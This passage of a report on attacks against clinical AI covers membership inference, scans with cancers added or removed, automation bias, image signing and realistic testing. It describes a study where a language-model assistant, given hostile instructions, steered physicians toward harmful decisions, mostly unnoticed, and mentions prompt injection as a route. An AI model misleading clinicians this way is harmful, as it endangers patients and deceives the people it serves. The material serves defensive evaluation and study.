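For models pretrained on X-rays, most of the loss in AUC came from using differential privacy at all. Tightening the privacy budget from 9 to 1 lowered the AUC by only about another 0.01, so a developer who accepts the initial loss has little reason to choose the looser budget. However, differential privacy in the fourth column does not protect the patients whose X-rays were used for pretraining. Protecting them too lowered the AUC by about another 0.05 under every budget.

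The loss in performance was greatest when there was little training data. The smallest collection had 12,000 training X-rays, and at the strictest privacy budget the AUC of the model pretrained on photographs fell from 0.885 to 0.594. With pretraining on X-rays, it fell only from 0.943 to 0.905. A small hospital may therefore benefit most from differential privacy but also lose the most performance, unless it can start from a model pretrained on the same type of image.

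Other studies report that differential privacy reduces performance by widely varying amounts. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, a model trained on 153,502 chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.897 without differential privacy and 0.874 with it, falling to 0.831 at a very strict privacy budget of 0.29. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and found that accuracy was often acceptable at a budget of about 10 but fell substantially at about 1. In one study they list, accuracy on skin photographs fell from 69% to 61% at a budget of 10 and to about 43% at 3.

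The measurements do not show that differential privacy maintains diagnostic accuracy in general, although some press accounts of the Nature audit suggest that it does. TUM quotes Kaissis as saying that the changes do not affect the model's calculations, and Physics World writes that diagnostic accuracy is maintained. Several studies in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues also found that differential privacy widened the gaps in accuracy between patient groups, so the patients most exposed to membership inference could also lose the most accuracy.

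A budget of 10 gives no useful guarantee under the formula above, although the model may still resist real attacks. Knolle and colleagues trained models on a large collection of heart traces with a budget of 1,000 and detected no effect of any patient's data. Those models learned from only one trace per patient, and the budget applied to each patient as a whole.

Most developers apply the budget to each record instead, which gives weaker protection to someone with several records. A patient with three X-rays and a budget of 1 for each has a total budget of 3, so the limit in the example rises from 0.27% to 2.0%. Knolle and colleagues still found detectable effects in a substantial share of records when they used a budget of 1 per record. To protect whole patients, they kept only each patient's latest trace, which cut one training set from 475,512 traces to 146,332. They expect better methods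 to lose less accuracy. A buyer should ask whether the budget applies to each record or each patient, as well as how large it is.

### Other models and less precise outputs

Choosing another type of model can reduce memorisation with little downside. Knolle and colleagues compared three types on the emergency department data, using them to predict hospital admission and critical outcomes.

| Model | AUC on new patients | Training records with a detectable effect |
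|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.834 | 93.53% |
| Neural network | 0.834 | 3.61% |
| Logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.77% |

The neural network ranked new patients as well as the random forest did, with a detectable effect on far fewer records. The test compared 100 models with 100 others, so it could find shifts too small for someone who sees only one model to detect, and a detectable effect therefore doesn't mean an attack would succeed. Still, developers of record-based software could run this comparison before release. Training all the random forests and logistic regression models took about four hours of processor time. For the largest set of heart traces, training 200 models took 1,069 hours on graphics processors.

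A hospital can also restrict who may query a model, or show less precise scores. Rounding removes some of the small differences that the attack relies on. In the made-up example of an unusual heart trace, the hospital's model gave a score of 0.97 and the others gave 0.60 to 0.75. If the software showed only a flag for scores above 0.5, every model would flag the trace. Restricting access doesn't change the model's accuracy. Showing only a flag would take information away from doctors who use the score to decide which patient to see first, but not from staff who would only have used the yes-or-no result. None of the studies cited here measured that loss.

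Memorisation can do harm even without an attacker, and restricting access does not prevent this. In simulations by Knolle and colleagues, models were more likely to miss a new disease in a returning patient if they had been trained on that patient's older records, which did not show the disease. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and the team had selected the data to include more new diseases than usual. But many models are used on the same population whose records trained them. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million of the programme's mammograms, though the team did not test that model. Applying differential privacy to whole patients almost eliminated the effect on later heart traces, leaving at most two affected records at any privacy budget tested.

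## Whether doctors notice altered scans and misleading advice

Experiments with practising doctors suggest that human review can protect patients when the doctor has evidence the attacker has not touched, and that it protects them much less otherwise. A common reply to laboratory attacks is that a clinician will catch the model's mistakes. Utah's Department of Commerce, for example, let the Doctronic pilot continue because physicians were reviewing every decision. Five radiology societies mention the idea that doctors and software can catch each other's errors in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, but add that recent studies question it.

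### What the attacker leaves for the doctor to see

Small-noise attacks leave the anatomy in an image intact, so a dermatologist who looks at the photograph still sees a melanoma even if the noise makes a model classify it as benign. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that an expert may easily catch such an attack because the model's answer does not match the picture. They also expect radiologists to notice if someone swaps in an entirely different image, since clinical notes and earlier scans would contradict it.

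An attacker can instead change the anatomy shown in a genuine scan by adding or removing a tumour. The model and the doctor then receive the same false evidence. Even a perfect model would be wrong about the patient, so training it to resist small noise would not help. The attacker has to alter the image before it reaches the radiologist, not just the copy that the software analyses.

### Lung scans with cancers added or removed

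In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used image-generating networks to add lung cancers to CT scans of healthy people and remove them from scans of patients. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing the study's purpose, taking about ten minutes over each. The team had added cancers to 30, removed them from another 30 and left 20 unchanged. It then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. It also tested a screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017.

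The table shows the share of altered scans that the radiologists misdiagnosed.

| Alteration | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

The team reports that the software misdiagnosed every altered scan. The paper's detailed results for the first trial show somewhat lower error rates for removed cancers. The radiologists were wrong in 81 of 90 readings (90%), and the software was wrong on 26 of 30 scans. On unaltered scans, the radiologists found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings and raised no false alarms, so the alterations caused the errors.

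Three-quarters of the scans in the first trial were fakes, but the only oddity anyone reported was noise in one of them. Warning radiologists about the attack helped mainly with added cancers, and one radiologist learned to recognise a pattern that revealed several of them. But the second trial had only five scans of each kind, so its figures of 60% and 87% represent 9 and 13 of 15 readings. Radiologists who knew about the attack recognised only 2 of 30 removals, and they suspected a removal in 5 of 23 places where there had been none.

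Unnoticed removals of real cancers are probably more dangerous for patients than added fake ones, because when a scan looks clean, nobody orders the test that would reveal the mistake. The radiologists thought that about a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed follow-up. A biopsy would show that there was no tumour, although the patient would have gone through a frightening and invasive procedure.

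The experiment used scans from a public collection, and the paper does not mention giving the radiologists earlier scans or referral notes. In a hospital, a tumour that was visible three months ago and has since vanished would attract attention. But a patient at a first screening has no earlier scan, and an attacker who can reach the archive might alter the old images too.

Researchers who count a radiologist's review as protection in a robustness test should give the radiologist the same altered file as the model, along with the notes and earlier scans that would be available in practice. In this experiment, unwarned radiologists working from the file caught at most a tenth of the removals and almost none of the additions. Researchers who assumed that radiologists would catch half of the model's errors would greatly overestimate the protection that review provides against this kind of attack.

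### Recognising an altered mammogram

Zhou and colleagues also changed the anatomy, this time in mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. They trained a diagnostic model that correctly classified 44 of 74 test images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. When the team removed the cancerous tissue from those 44 images, the model missed 42 of the cancers (95.5%). It also raised false alarms on 209 of the 319 healthy images (65.5%) after the team added cancerous tissue to them.

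Together, the alterations fooled the model in 251 of 363 cases, or 69.1%. This figure leaves out the mistakes the model made without any attack, including missing 30 of the 74 cancers. It also depends on the mix of images. With equal numbers of removals and additions, the same success rates would average about 80%.

The model accurately classified what the altered images showed, with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 on real images. The added and removed tumours were apparently easier for it to classify than real ones. Measured against the patients' true condition, the same results give an AUC of 0.06, close to the worst possible score of 0.

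Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake. Half of the 436 images in the first mixed set were altered. The team next showed the radiologists 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences displayed, and tested them on a new set of 440.

| Years of experience | Fakes recognised, before training | Fakes recognised, after | Real images recognised, before | Real images recognised, after |
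|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training helped two of the radiologists recognise more fakes, but one of them then also mistrusted about half of the real images. The least experienced radiologist got worse at spotting fakes after training. Experience did not predict success, since the radiologist with the longest career recognised the fewest fakes before training.

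If attacks are rare, false alarms seem likely to be too disruptive, although Zhou and colleagues suggest that some may be acceptable. If 10 of 100,000 mammograms were altered, the radiologist who recognised 70% of fakes and 95% of real images would catch seven of the ten but also call about 5,000 genuine images fake. Only about one alarm in 700 would be correct, and staff would soon stop acting on them.

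Some of this mistrust may have come from the experiment, because the team had shrunk the mammograms to roughly half their original width and height. When it showed the radiologists 100 images that were all real, without telling them so, three of the five failed to recognise at least 40% of them as real. At full resolution, the radiologists might have recognised more of the real images, and the fakes might have been easier or harder to spot.

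The radiologists also never had to make a diagnosis. A doctor looking for cancer might notice fewer fakes than one told to look for fakes, as the first CT trial suggests. But a doctor might also miss a fake and still reach the right diagnosis by using an earlier mammogram. A test of human review should therefore record both the diagnosis and any suspicion that the image is fake, and report how often readers doubt real images.

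Radiologists also often miss fakes made by newer image generators. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which 17 radiologists at 12 centres viewed a set of X-rays, half of them generated by ChatGPT. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% had spotted the fakes. Once they knew that the set contained generated images, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Experience again made no difference.

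These images were entirely fake, not altered scans of real patients, so a hospital's notes and earlier images would help doctors more than in the CT experiment. The study's lead researcher, Mickael Tordjman, lists signs such as overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines. The researchers concede that future versions of the generator may no longer leave the same traces (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), so training doctors to look for them may help only briefly.

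### An intact image and a wrong answer from the software

If a small-noise attack fools the software and leaves the picture intact, a doctor can catch it only by trusting their own reading over the software's. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments that tested this without an attacker. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A radiologist would face much the same situation after a successful small-noise attack.

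When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to routine screening, because real products make far fewer errors and nobody's health depended on the study's ratings. The warning is sound, but radiologists could also trust a product more if it rarely makes errors, which would help an attacker who needs only one wrong answer.

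Software can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a cancer. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the software had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. An attack that only suppresses a flag might therefore make doctors more likely to miss the cancer too, even though it is still visible in the image.

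Not every study found that experts follow bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, including some on which the software had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these falsely marked scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the software and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time with or without it. Each group supplied only 30 ratings, so the study cannot rule out a smaller effect on experts, but the result is a reason to test the people who will do the reviewing.

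Some systems are used without a doctor checking the images. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people for diabetic eye disease with no specialist review at the point of care. Nobody in such a clinic would notice if a photograph of diseased eyes was classified as healthy, so laboratory results on eye images would hold up better there than in a radiology department.

Doctors can also fail to notice that software performs badly overall, because they see its mistakes one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. If staff did not notice these failures, which involved no attacker, a hospital should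 not expect them to notice an attack that makes software that uses patient records slightly worse.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who override the software may also be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Sánchez points out that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable too. If doctors fear liability for overriding the software more than liability for following it, they may accept a manipulated answer even when they doubt it.

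### An assistant told to mislead

A classifier gives a score or a flag, but a language model can also generate arguments for its answer and replies to a doctor's doubts. Barrit and colleagues tested how well physicians resist such persuasion in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The physicians worked through anonymised cases from this field.

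Each physician used the same language model under two sets of instructions, without knowing that the instructions differed. Under one set, the model steered them towards correct decisions, and under the other, towards harmful ones. An expert panel had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful. The team analysed 2,485 decisions that the model had tried to influence.

| Measure | Helpful instructions | Hostile instructions |
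|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the hostile assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two said they suspected it of systematically steering or manipulating them. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

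Resistance may still have varied a lot between physicians. If the decisions were split evenly between the two conditions, each physician made five or six with the hostile assistant. If each of these decisions had carried the same 49% risk, only about four to eight of the 225 physicians would have avoided all harmful decisions, but 35 did. Some physicians may have been harder to mislead, or some cases easier to get right. Finding out which would be useful, because a hospital could teach its staff the habits of physicians who resist bad advice, but could not easily change the cases it receives.

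The comparison probably overstates the harm relative to working without AI. The helpful assistant pushed physicians towards the right answer, so part of the fall from 83% to 25% may reflect the loss of that help. A third group without an assistant would show how much. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, included such a comparison in a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate than having no explanation, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy. This suggests that misleading advice can do harm beyond the loss of help, at least among beginners.

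The experiment by Barrit and colleagues also began with the attacker already in control of the assistant. In practice, someone would have to change the assistant's instructions or get hostile ones past the software another way, such as by prompt injection, and the hostile behaviour would have to last through a whole conversation. The 49% is the chance that a harmful decision follows once all this has happened, and does not measure how likely the attack is.

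The cases were selected too, because the experts had to identify a harmful option that the assistant could promote, and not every clinical decision offers one that sounds reasonable. The anonymised cases also had no patient to examine again. On a real ward, a nurse might question an odd order, a colleague might disagree, or a pharmacist might stop a dose. They could prevent some of the harm, unless they consulted the same assistant.

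Even so, the 49% figure is a reason not to assume that requiring a doctor's approval will block most bad advice. A test should measure the final decisions doctors make with the assistant, and include a third group of doctors working alone. For a conversational product, showing the doctor one finished answer would not be enough, because the assistant could change its argument after each objection.

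Of the 190 affected physicians, 49 (about 26%) reported something unusual. If ten physicians in one hospital were misled and each independently had a 26% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%. Even a low reporting rate could therefore expose an assistant that is misleading a whole department, provided somebody collects the reports and takes them seriously. It would do little to protect the first patient or to stop an attack aimed at a single person. Busy physicians might also report less often than participants in a study.

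General training in AI does not seem to protect doctors from misleading advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients, and about 70% did. Those who might receive advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial does not show whether training reduced the effect. Lay people may not notice misleading advice either. In an experiment described by Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), most participants called the misleading advisers helpful.

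### Signing images at the scanner

Radiologists recognise altered anatomy so unreliably that it makes more sense to have a computer check whether the file has changed. With a digital signature, the scanner computes a hash $h(x)$ of the image $x$ and signs it with a secret key $k$:

$$s = \operatorname{Sign}_k(h(x))$$

The signature $s$ is stored with the image. Anyone who receives a file $x'$ can compute its hash and use the scanner's public key to check whether the signature matches. If even one pixel has changed, the check fails. A hash stored in the same file would not be enough, because an attacker who altered the image could also replace the hash. To replace the signature, the attacker would need the scanner's secret key.

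Checking a scan's digital signature works equally well against faint noise and an added tumour, because it does not depend on how the change looks. Mirsky and colleagues consider it the best way to detect their attack. In 2019, the standard file format for medical images could already store digital signatures, and some suppliers of image archives offered the feature, but the team had never seen it used.

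An authorised test in one hospital showed that its scans also travelled across the internal network without encryption. The supplier of the hospital's scan archive, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the testers that its hospitals did not enable encryption because "it is not common practice". Some archives did not support it. These findings are seven years old and come from one hospital and one supplier, so a buyer should ask whether a product encrypts scans today.

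Encryption protects a scan as it travels between two computers, but someone with access to the archive could still alter the stored copy. A digital signature would expose that change, as long as the radiologist's viewer and the AI software both check it and refuse or flag any file that fails. The AI software has to check the signature before it resizes the image, because any legitimate processing also invalidates the signature.

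A valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it, so it does not rule out that an attacker already controlled the scanner. If the signature covers only the pixels, someone could attach a genuine scan to the wrong patient, so it should also cover the patient's identity and the time. Older scans will have no signature, so hospitals have to decide how staff should treat them. RSNA also recommends linking the signature to the technologist who took the image, and embedding invisible watermarks. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical products that used watermarks, possibly because watermarks add noise that could interfere with a diagnosis.

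Signatures offer much less protection against a misleading assistant. A supplier could sign the assistant's instructions to expose unauthorised changes. But a referral letter containing a hidden instruction could still carry a valid signature from the clinic that sent it, and signing the assistant's output wouldn't expose the bad advice, because the assistant did produce it.

### When a second reading helps

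A second radiologist who reads the same altered file may add little. In the CT experiment, the radiologists and the software agreed closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Suppose each of two readers misses an altered scan with probability $m$, and their errors have a correlation of $r$. The chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

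After the warning, the error rate for added cancers was 60%, so two readers with unrelated errors would both be wrong 36% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure, since the kappa does not measure shared errors alone), both would be wrong about 55% of the time, only slightly less often than one reader. Before the warning, the error rate was 99%, so a second reader would have made almost no difference whether or not the errors were related.

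A second reading is more valuable if it uses different evidence. For a suspicious scan, the second reader could compare the archived copy with the original on the scanner, look at an earlier examination or order a new one. For advice from an assistant, a colleague should see the patient's data before hearing its recommendation. A doctor who passes the advice on as a personal opinion could spread any error in it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' performance about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

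A hospital could defend against small-noise attacks by having the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the software's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin conditions. Clinicians deferred more to the tool when they saw its answer before forming their own. If the doctor decides first, a disagreement with the software becomes visible and can prompt a third opinion. In breast screening, where two radiologists traditionally read each image, software can work as an independent reader or as an assistant that shows its marks while the radiologist decides. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that using software as an assistant involves the most interaction with the radiologist and needs adequate reader studies before hospitals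 adopt it.

Independent readings take time, and saving that time is one of the main reasons to buy the software. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. A screening programme that kept two unaided readings of every image to protect against attacks would lose most of that saving. Checking signatures takes radiologists almost no time, so a programme could check them on every image and keep the extra readings for cases where the software and the first reader disagree.

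## What the cases share, and what a realistic test must model

A hospital that digitally signs its scans can defeat an attack without changing the model. Alert thresholds, query limits and lists of permitted drugs can have a similar effect. Testing the model alone therefore can't show how safe the whole system is. None of the experiments compared below followed an attack from the attacker's point of entry to a change in a patient's care.

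| Attack and main studies | Data | Access assumed | Left out | Effect of more realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images prepared on another model: Bortsova and colleagues | Public eye, chest and tissue images | None to the target, but good guesses about its design and training | Scanner, hospital software, threshold, doctor | Weaker when the guesses were wrong |
| Altered chest X-rays: Ghamizi and colleagues | Public X-rays from the United States and Spain | The whole model, or other public models | Same measure without an attack, threshold, doctor | Unclear, because some models fail at a new hospital anyway |
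| Backdoors: Chang and colleagues | Public intensive-care records and heart traces | Part of the training data and some later inputs | Plausibility checks, device filters, repeat tests | Weaker when many participants trained the model together |
| Hiding record access: Xu and colleagues | A year of one hospital's access logs | The model and much of the log | How an employee would get either | Much weaker |
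| Hidden instructions: Clusmann and colleagues, Lee and colleagues | Images from 18 patients, 12 invented conversations | Text or images on their way to the model | Product rules, prescribers | Weaker behind fixed rules, perhaps unchanged for a patient using a chatbot alone |
| Membership inference: Chang and colleagues, Knolle and colleagues | Heart traces, several clinical datasets | Precise outputs and the person's record, sometimes comparison models | How the attacker gets them | Weaker with little knowledge, stronger for unusual patients |
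| Altered scans and hostile assistants: Mirsky and colleagues, Barrit and colleagues | Public CT scans, anonymised cases | The scan before the doctor sees it, or the assistant's instructions | Earlier scans, notes, colleagues | Stronger than expected, because the attacks misled doctors too |

### Realistic conditions can also help the attacker

The laboratory figures in the table are not upper limits on how well real attacks can do. Adding a radiologist to the CT experiment made it more realistic but gave almost no protection, because the radiologist read the same altered file.

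Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) give a more general reason in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. They examined deployed AI systems with millions of users, and had full access to the software. They argue that most real attackers can't make the very small input changes that most published attacks rely on, but also aren't limited to small changes. A test that uses only faint noise can therefore overestimate the risk from an outsider who can't alter the pixels and underestimate the risk from an insider who can replace the whole scan.

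Robust accuracy also describes only one fixed attacker, while real attackers change their methods when something fails. Evtimov and colleagues point out that attackers have repeatedly defeated defences with high robust accuracy when they knew how those defences worked.

Suppliers could exploit this by adding only the conditions that hinder an attacker. A supplier might count every image that compression repaired as a failed attack and assume that doctors catch half of the rest, but leave out repeated attempts and corrupt insiders. The estimated risk would look realistic but be far too low. A fair test plan also has to include the conditions that help an attacker.

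### Faults between the components

Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not fix these weaknesses. Sometimes one model failed to stop an invalid input, and later models then processed data they were not built for.

For example, a hospital might use one model to reject poor-quality X-rays, a second to look for a collapsed lung in the rest, and a rule that moves X-rays with high scores up the radiologist's queue. If the rule treats a missing score as a low one, a rejected X-ray of a very sick patient goes to the bottom. Both models would work as designed when tested separately, so finding the fault would require testing the whole chain. The fault could harm patients even without an attacker.

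Updating a model can also cause problems. Evtimov and colleagues saw software that relied on a model's outputs following a familiar distribution, so engineers could not quickly replace a vulnerable model. In a hospital, a new version might give every patient a slightly lower score, and the old alert threshold would then miss some patients. The team found it easier to leave the model unchanged and put separate defences around it, which engineers can update faster. Any such update is a reason to repeat the test.

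The paper also recommends that people besides the designers evaluate a system's security. It reports no success rates, so testers can use it to decide where to look but not to estimate how common each fault is.

A hospital should test a copy of the system, with written permission from everyone whose software is involved. The copy should have the same versions and settings as the live product, use invented or de-identified patient data, and have no connection to live records, prescriptions or messages. Most buyers can't run poisoning tests, which require retraining the model, or membership inference tests, which require knowing whose records trained it, so the developer usually has to run both.

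### Local data and plausible values

The test should use recent cases from the hospital's own machines, with labels that clinicians have checked. Otherwise a tester may blame an attack for a drop in performance caused by moving the model to a new hospital, or call a model robust when its performance was already too low to fall much further.

Small hospitals will have few suitable cases, which limits what a good result can prove. If an attack's true success rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%. A hospital that saw no successes in 100 attempts could rule out a rate of 20%, but not one of 2%.

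For patient records, the tester also has to decide which changes are possible. A single perturbation budget for every input, as in the image experiments, makes little sense. If an attack changes fixed values or breaks the relations between measurements, it will produce records that no real patient could have, and the tester will overestimate the danger.

A test that allows only small changes can miss realistic attacks. Suppose someone replaces a dangerously high potassium result of 6.1 with 4.2. The change is large, but a plausibility check would accept it because 4.2 is a normal value. The limit for each input should therefore depend on what the attacker could get the hospital's systems to record, not on how much the value changes.

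### What compression and resizing do to an attack

Hospital software may compress an image before a model receives it, which can undo an attack by accident. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that JPEG compression often reversed small changes made with the single-step gradient method. Compression stopped working as the changes grew, and the paper concludes that it cannot provide security by itself.

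JPEG's method helps explain this. It describes each small block of an image as a mixture of standard patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern. Suppose the amounts are rounded to multiples of 10 and one of them is 30. If an attack raises it to 34, compression rounds it back to 30, but if the attack raises it to 36, compression rounds it up to 40 and increases the change from 6 to 10.

Other experiments found similar benefits. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that both formats raised accuracy on attacked images and JPEG2000 did better, especially at high compression. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposes JPEG as a deliberate defence, partly because it requires no knowledge of the model or the attack, and tests it on small everyday pictures and traffic signs. *When Background Matters* provides some evidence from medical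 images, where image clean-up also weakened the attack.

Resizing can weaken an attack by averaging. If software shrinks an X-ray from 2,240 to 224 pixels on each side, and each new pixel is the average of $n = 100$ old ones, the change that reaches the model is

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

If each of the $n = 100$ original pixels changes by $\epsilon$ up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and their average typically moves by only $\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$, or a tenth of $\epsilon$, but if all 100 change in the same direction, the full $\epsilon$ reaches the model.

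So the protection works only if the attacker doesn't account for the resizing. The 2016 compression study cites work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio in which some altered images still fooled a model after being printed and photographed, which changes an image much more than most hospital software does. Compression also doesn't protect against an added tumour or a false laboratory value. Because nobody chose the compression settings for security, a routine update could change them and remove the protection without anyone noticing.

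A tester should therefore send every attacked file through the hospital's exact processing chain and run the test twice, once with an attacker who knows nothing about the chain and once with an attacker who has designed the attack around it. If the results differ greatly, the system is safe only as long as its settings stay secret. Testing without the chain usually exaggerates what an uninformed attacker could do, but it can also hide weaknesses in the resizing step.

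### Thresholds, access and monitoring

A realistic test has to count the alerts an attack changes at the threshold the hospital uses. Many studies instead report the AUC, which ignores the threshold. Suppose an attack lowers every patient's risk score by 0.05. The ranking stays the same, so the AUC does not change, but every patient whose score was less than 0.05 above the threshold loses their alert. If that is 2% of patients, a ward with 5,000 admissions a year would lose 100 alerts. An attack can also lower the AUC without changing any alerts, by scrambling the order of patients who all stay far above the threshold.

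Each test should also start from a particular person's access, such as a nurse's login, a supplier's maintenance account or a patient's messages. The tester should record what else the attack required, including data, time and outside help. Otherwise, a test can combine access and knowledge that no ordinary user has, as in the attack on record monitoring, which assumed that one employee knew both the model and much of the log. Testers should assess a thief or corrupt insider who does have that combination separately, and should not average the result with the others.

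Monitoring affects the result because few attacks work immediately. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's parameters. They suggest that after several suspicious inputs, a system should stop accepting new ones and showing responses. If the test copy lacks the live system's query limits, a tester may report a success that took thousands of queries, although the live system would have blocked the account long before. Alarms also protect the system only if someone responds in time. If the hospital's security team doesn't read them until Monday morning, an attacker who starts on Friday night can continue all weekend.

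### Human review and the harm of each error

Reviewers in the test should work as they do on an ordinary day, with the same files, notes and time per case, and attacked cases should be rare. Leaving reviewers out may overstate the harm from faint noise, because a doctor can still read the image correctly. If testers assume how often reviewers catch errors instead of measuring it, they may badly understate the harm from altered anatomy or persuasive advice.

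The last step is to weigh the errors. If $n_j$ is the number of errors of type $j$ and $h_j$ the harm of each, the total is

$$H = \sum_j n_j h_j$$

Suppose two attacks are each tried on 100 patients. The first causes 40 false alarms, each leading to one unnecessary repeat test, which counts as 1 unit of harm. The second causes three missed cancers, which count as 50 units each. The first attack has the higher success rate (40% against 3%), but the second does almost four times as much harm (150 units against 40). A hospital that looked only at success rates would address the less harmful attack first.

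People will disagree about the weights, so a report should also give the raw counts. In this example, the second attack is still worse as long as a missed cancer counts as more than about 13 repeat tests, and few doctors would give it a lower weight than that.

### Combining the rates

Suppose a tester has measured three steps for an altered image, with these invented results: 40% of attacks transfer to the hospital's model, 70% of those survive preprocessing, and 60% of those pass human review. If $T$, $S$ and $R$ stand for the three steps, the share that succeeds is

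$$P(T)\,P(S \mid T)\,P(R \mid T,S) = 0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.168$$

Out of 1,000 attacks, 400 would transfer, 280 of those would survive preprocessing, and 168 would pass review. The success rate would be 16.8%, less than half the 40% found by testing transfer alone.

The calculation works only if each rate describes the attacks that got through the earlier steps. If the tester had instead measured 40%, 70% and 60% separately over all 1,000 attacks, the share that passed all three steps could be anything from zero to 40%. The steps are probably related. A bold change may transfer well and survive compression, but a doctor is more likely to see it. To get the right rates, the tester should follow the same attacked files through all three steps.

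Nor is 16.8% a limit on what a determined attacker can achieve. Someone who has allowed for the preprocessing might get every transferred image through it, which would raise the rate to 24%. They could also keep trying. In the example, 72% of attempts fail before review, and perhaps nobody notices those. Another 11.2% reach a doctor who catches them. If attempts are independent and the first catch ends the attack, an attacker with unlimited tries eventually succeeds with a probability of

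$$\frac{0.168}{0.168 + 0.112} = 0.6$$

This equals the rate at which altered images pass review. Transfer and preprocessing only delay such an attacker, who can fail at those steps and try again without penalty. If the system blocked the attacker after three attempts, the chance of success would fall to about 38%. That is still more than twice the chance with a single attempt, so a test report should state how many attempts the test allowed.

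Assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently can overstate the chances of an attacker who targets one patient, since a second attempt on the same scan may fail for the same reason as the first. An attacker who can pick among thousands of scans can avoid this problem by choosing the ones where the attack works best.

### AI agents that follow an audit plan

Few hospitals have staff who can program these attacks, but AI agents may be able to do it for them. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Michael Eniolade, July 2026) tested three language models as agents. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and a written plan, and had to program four tests and combine the results into one score. Each agent made three attempts at each of six versions of the task, three using breast cancer data and three using intensive-care records.

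Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 audits. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, completed 11. The 18 audits cost about $12 with Claude and $8 with GPT-4.1, and Claude needed roughly 25 minutes for all six versions. Carrying out a written plan is therefore no longer expensive, at least for simple models like these.

An audit counted as complete if its results were close enough to reference values that Eniolade had calculated with the same plan. The study therefore shows that two agents could follow instructions. It doesn't show that a model with a high score is safe, which depends on whether the plan measures the right things. The score is

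$$100\,(0.35\,s_1 + 0.25\,s_2 + 0.20\,s_3 + 0.20\,s_4)$$

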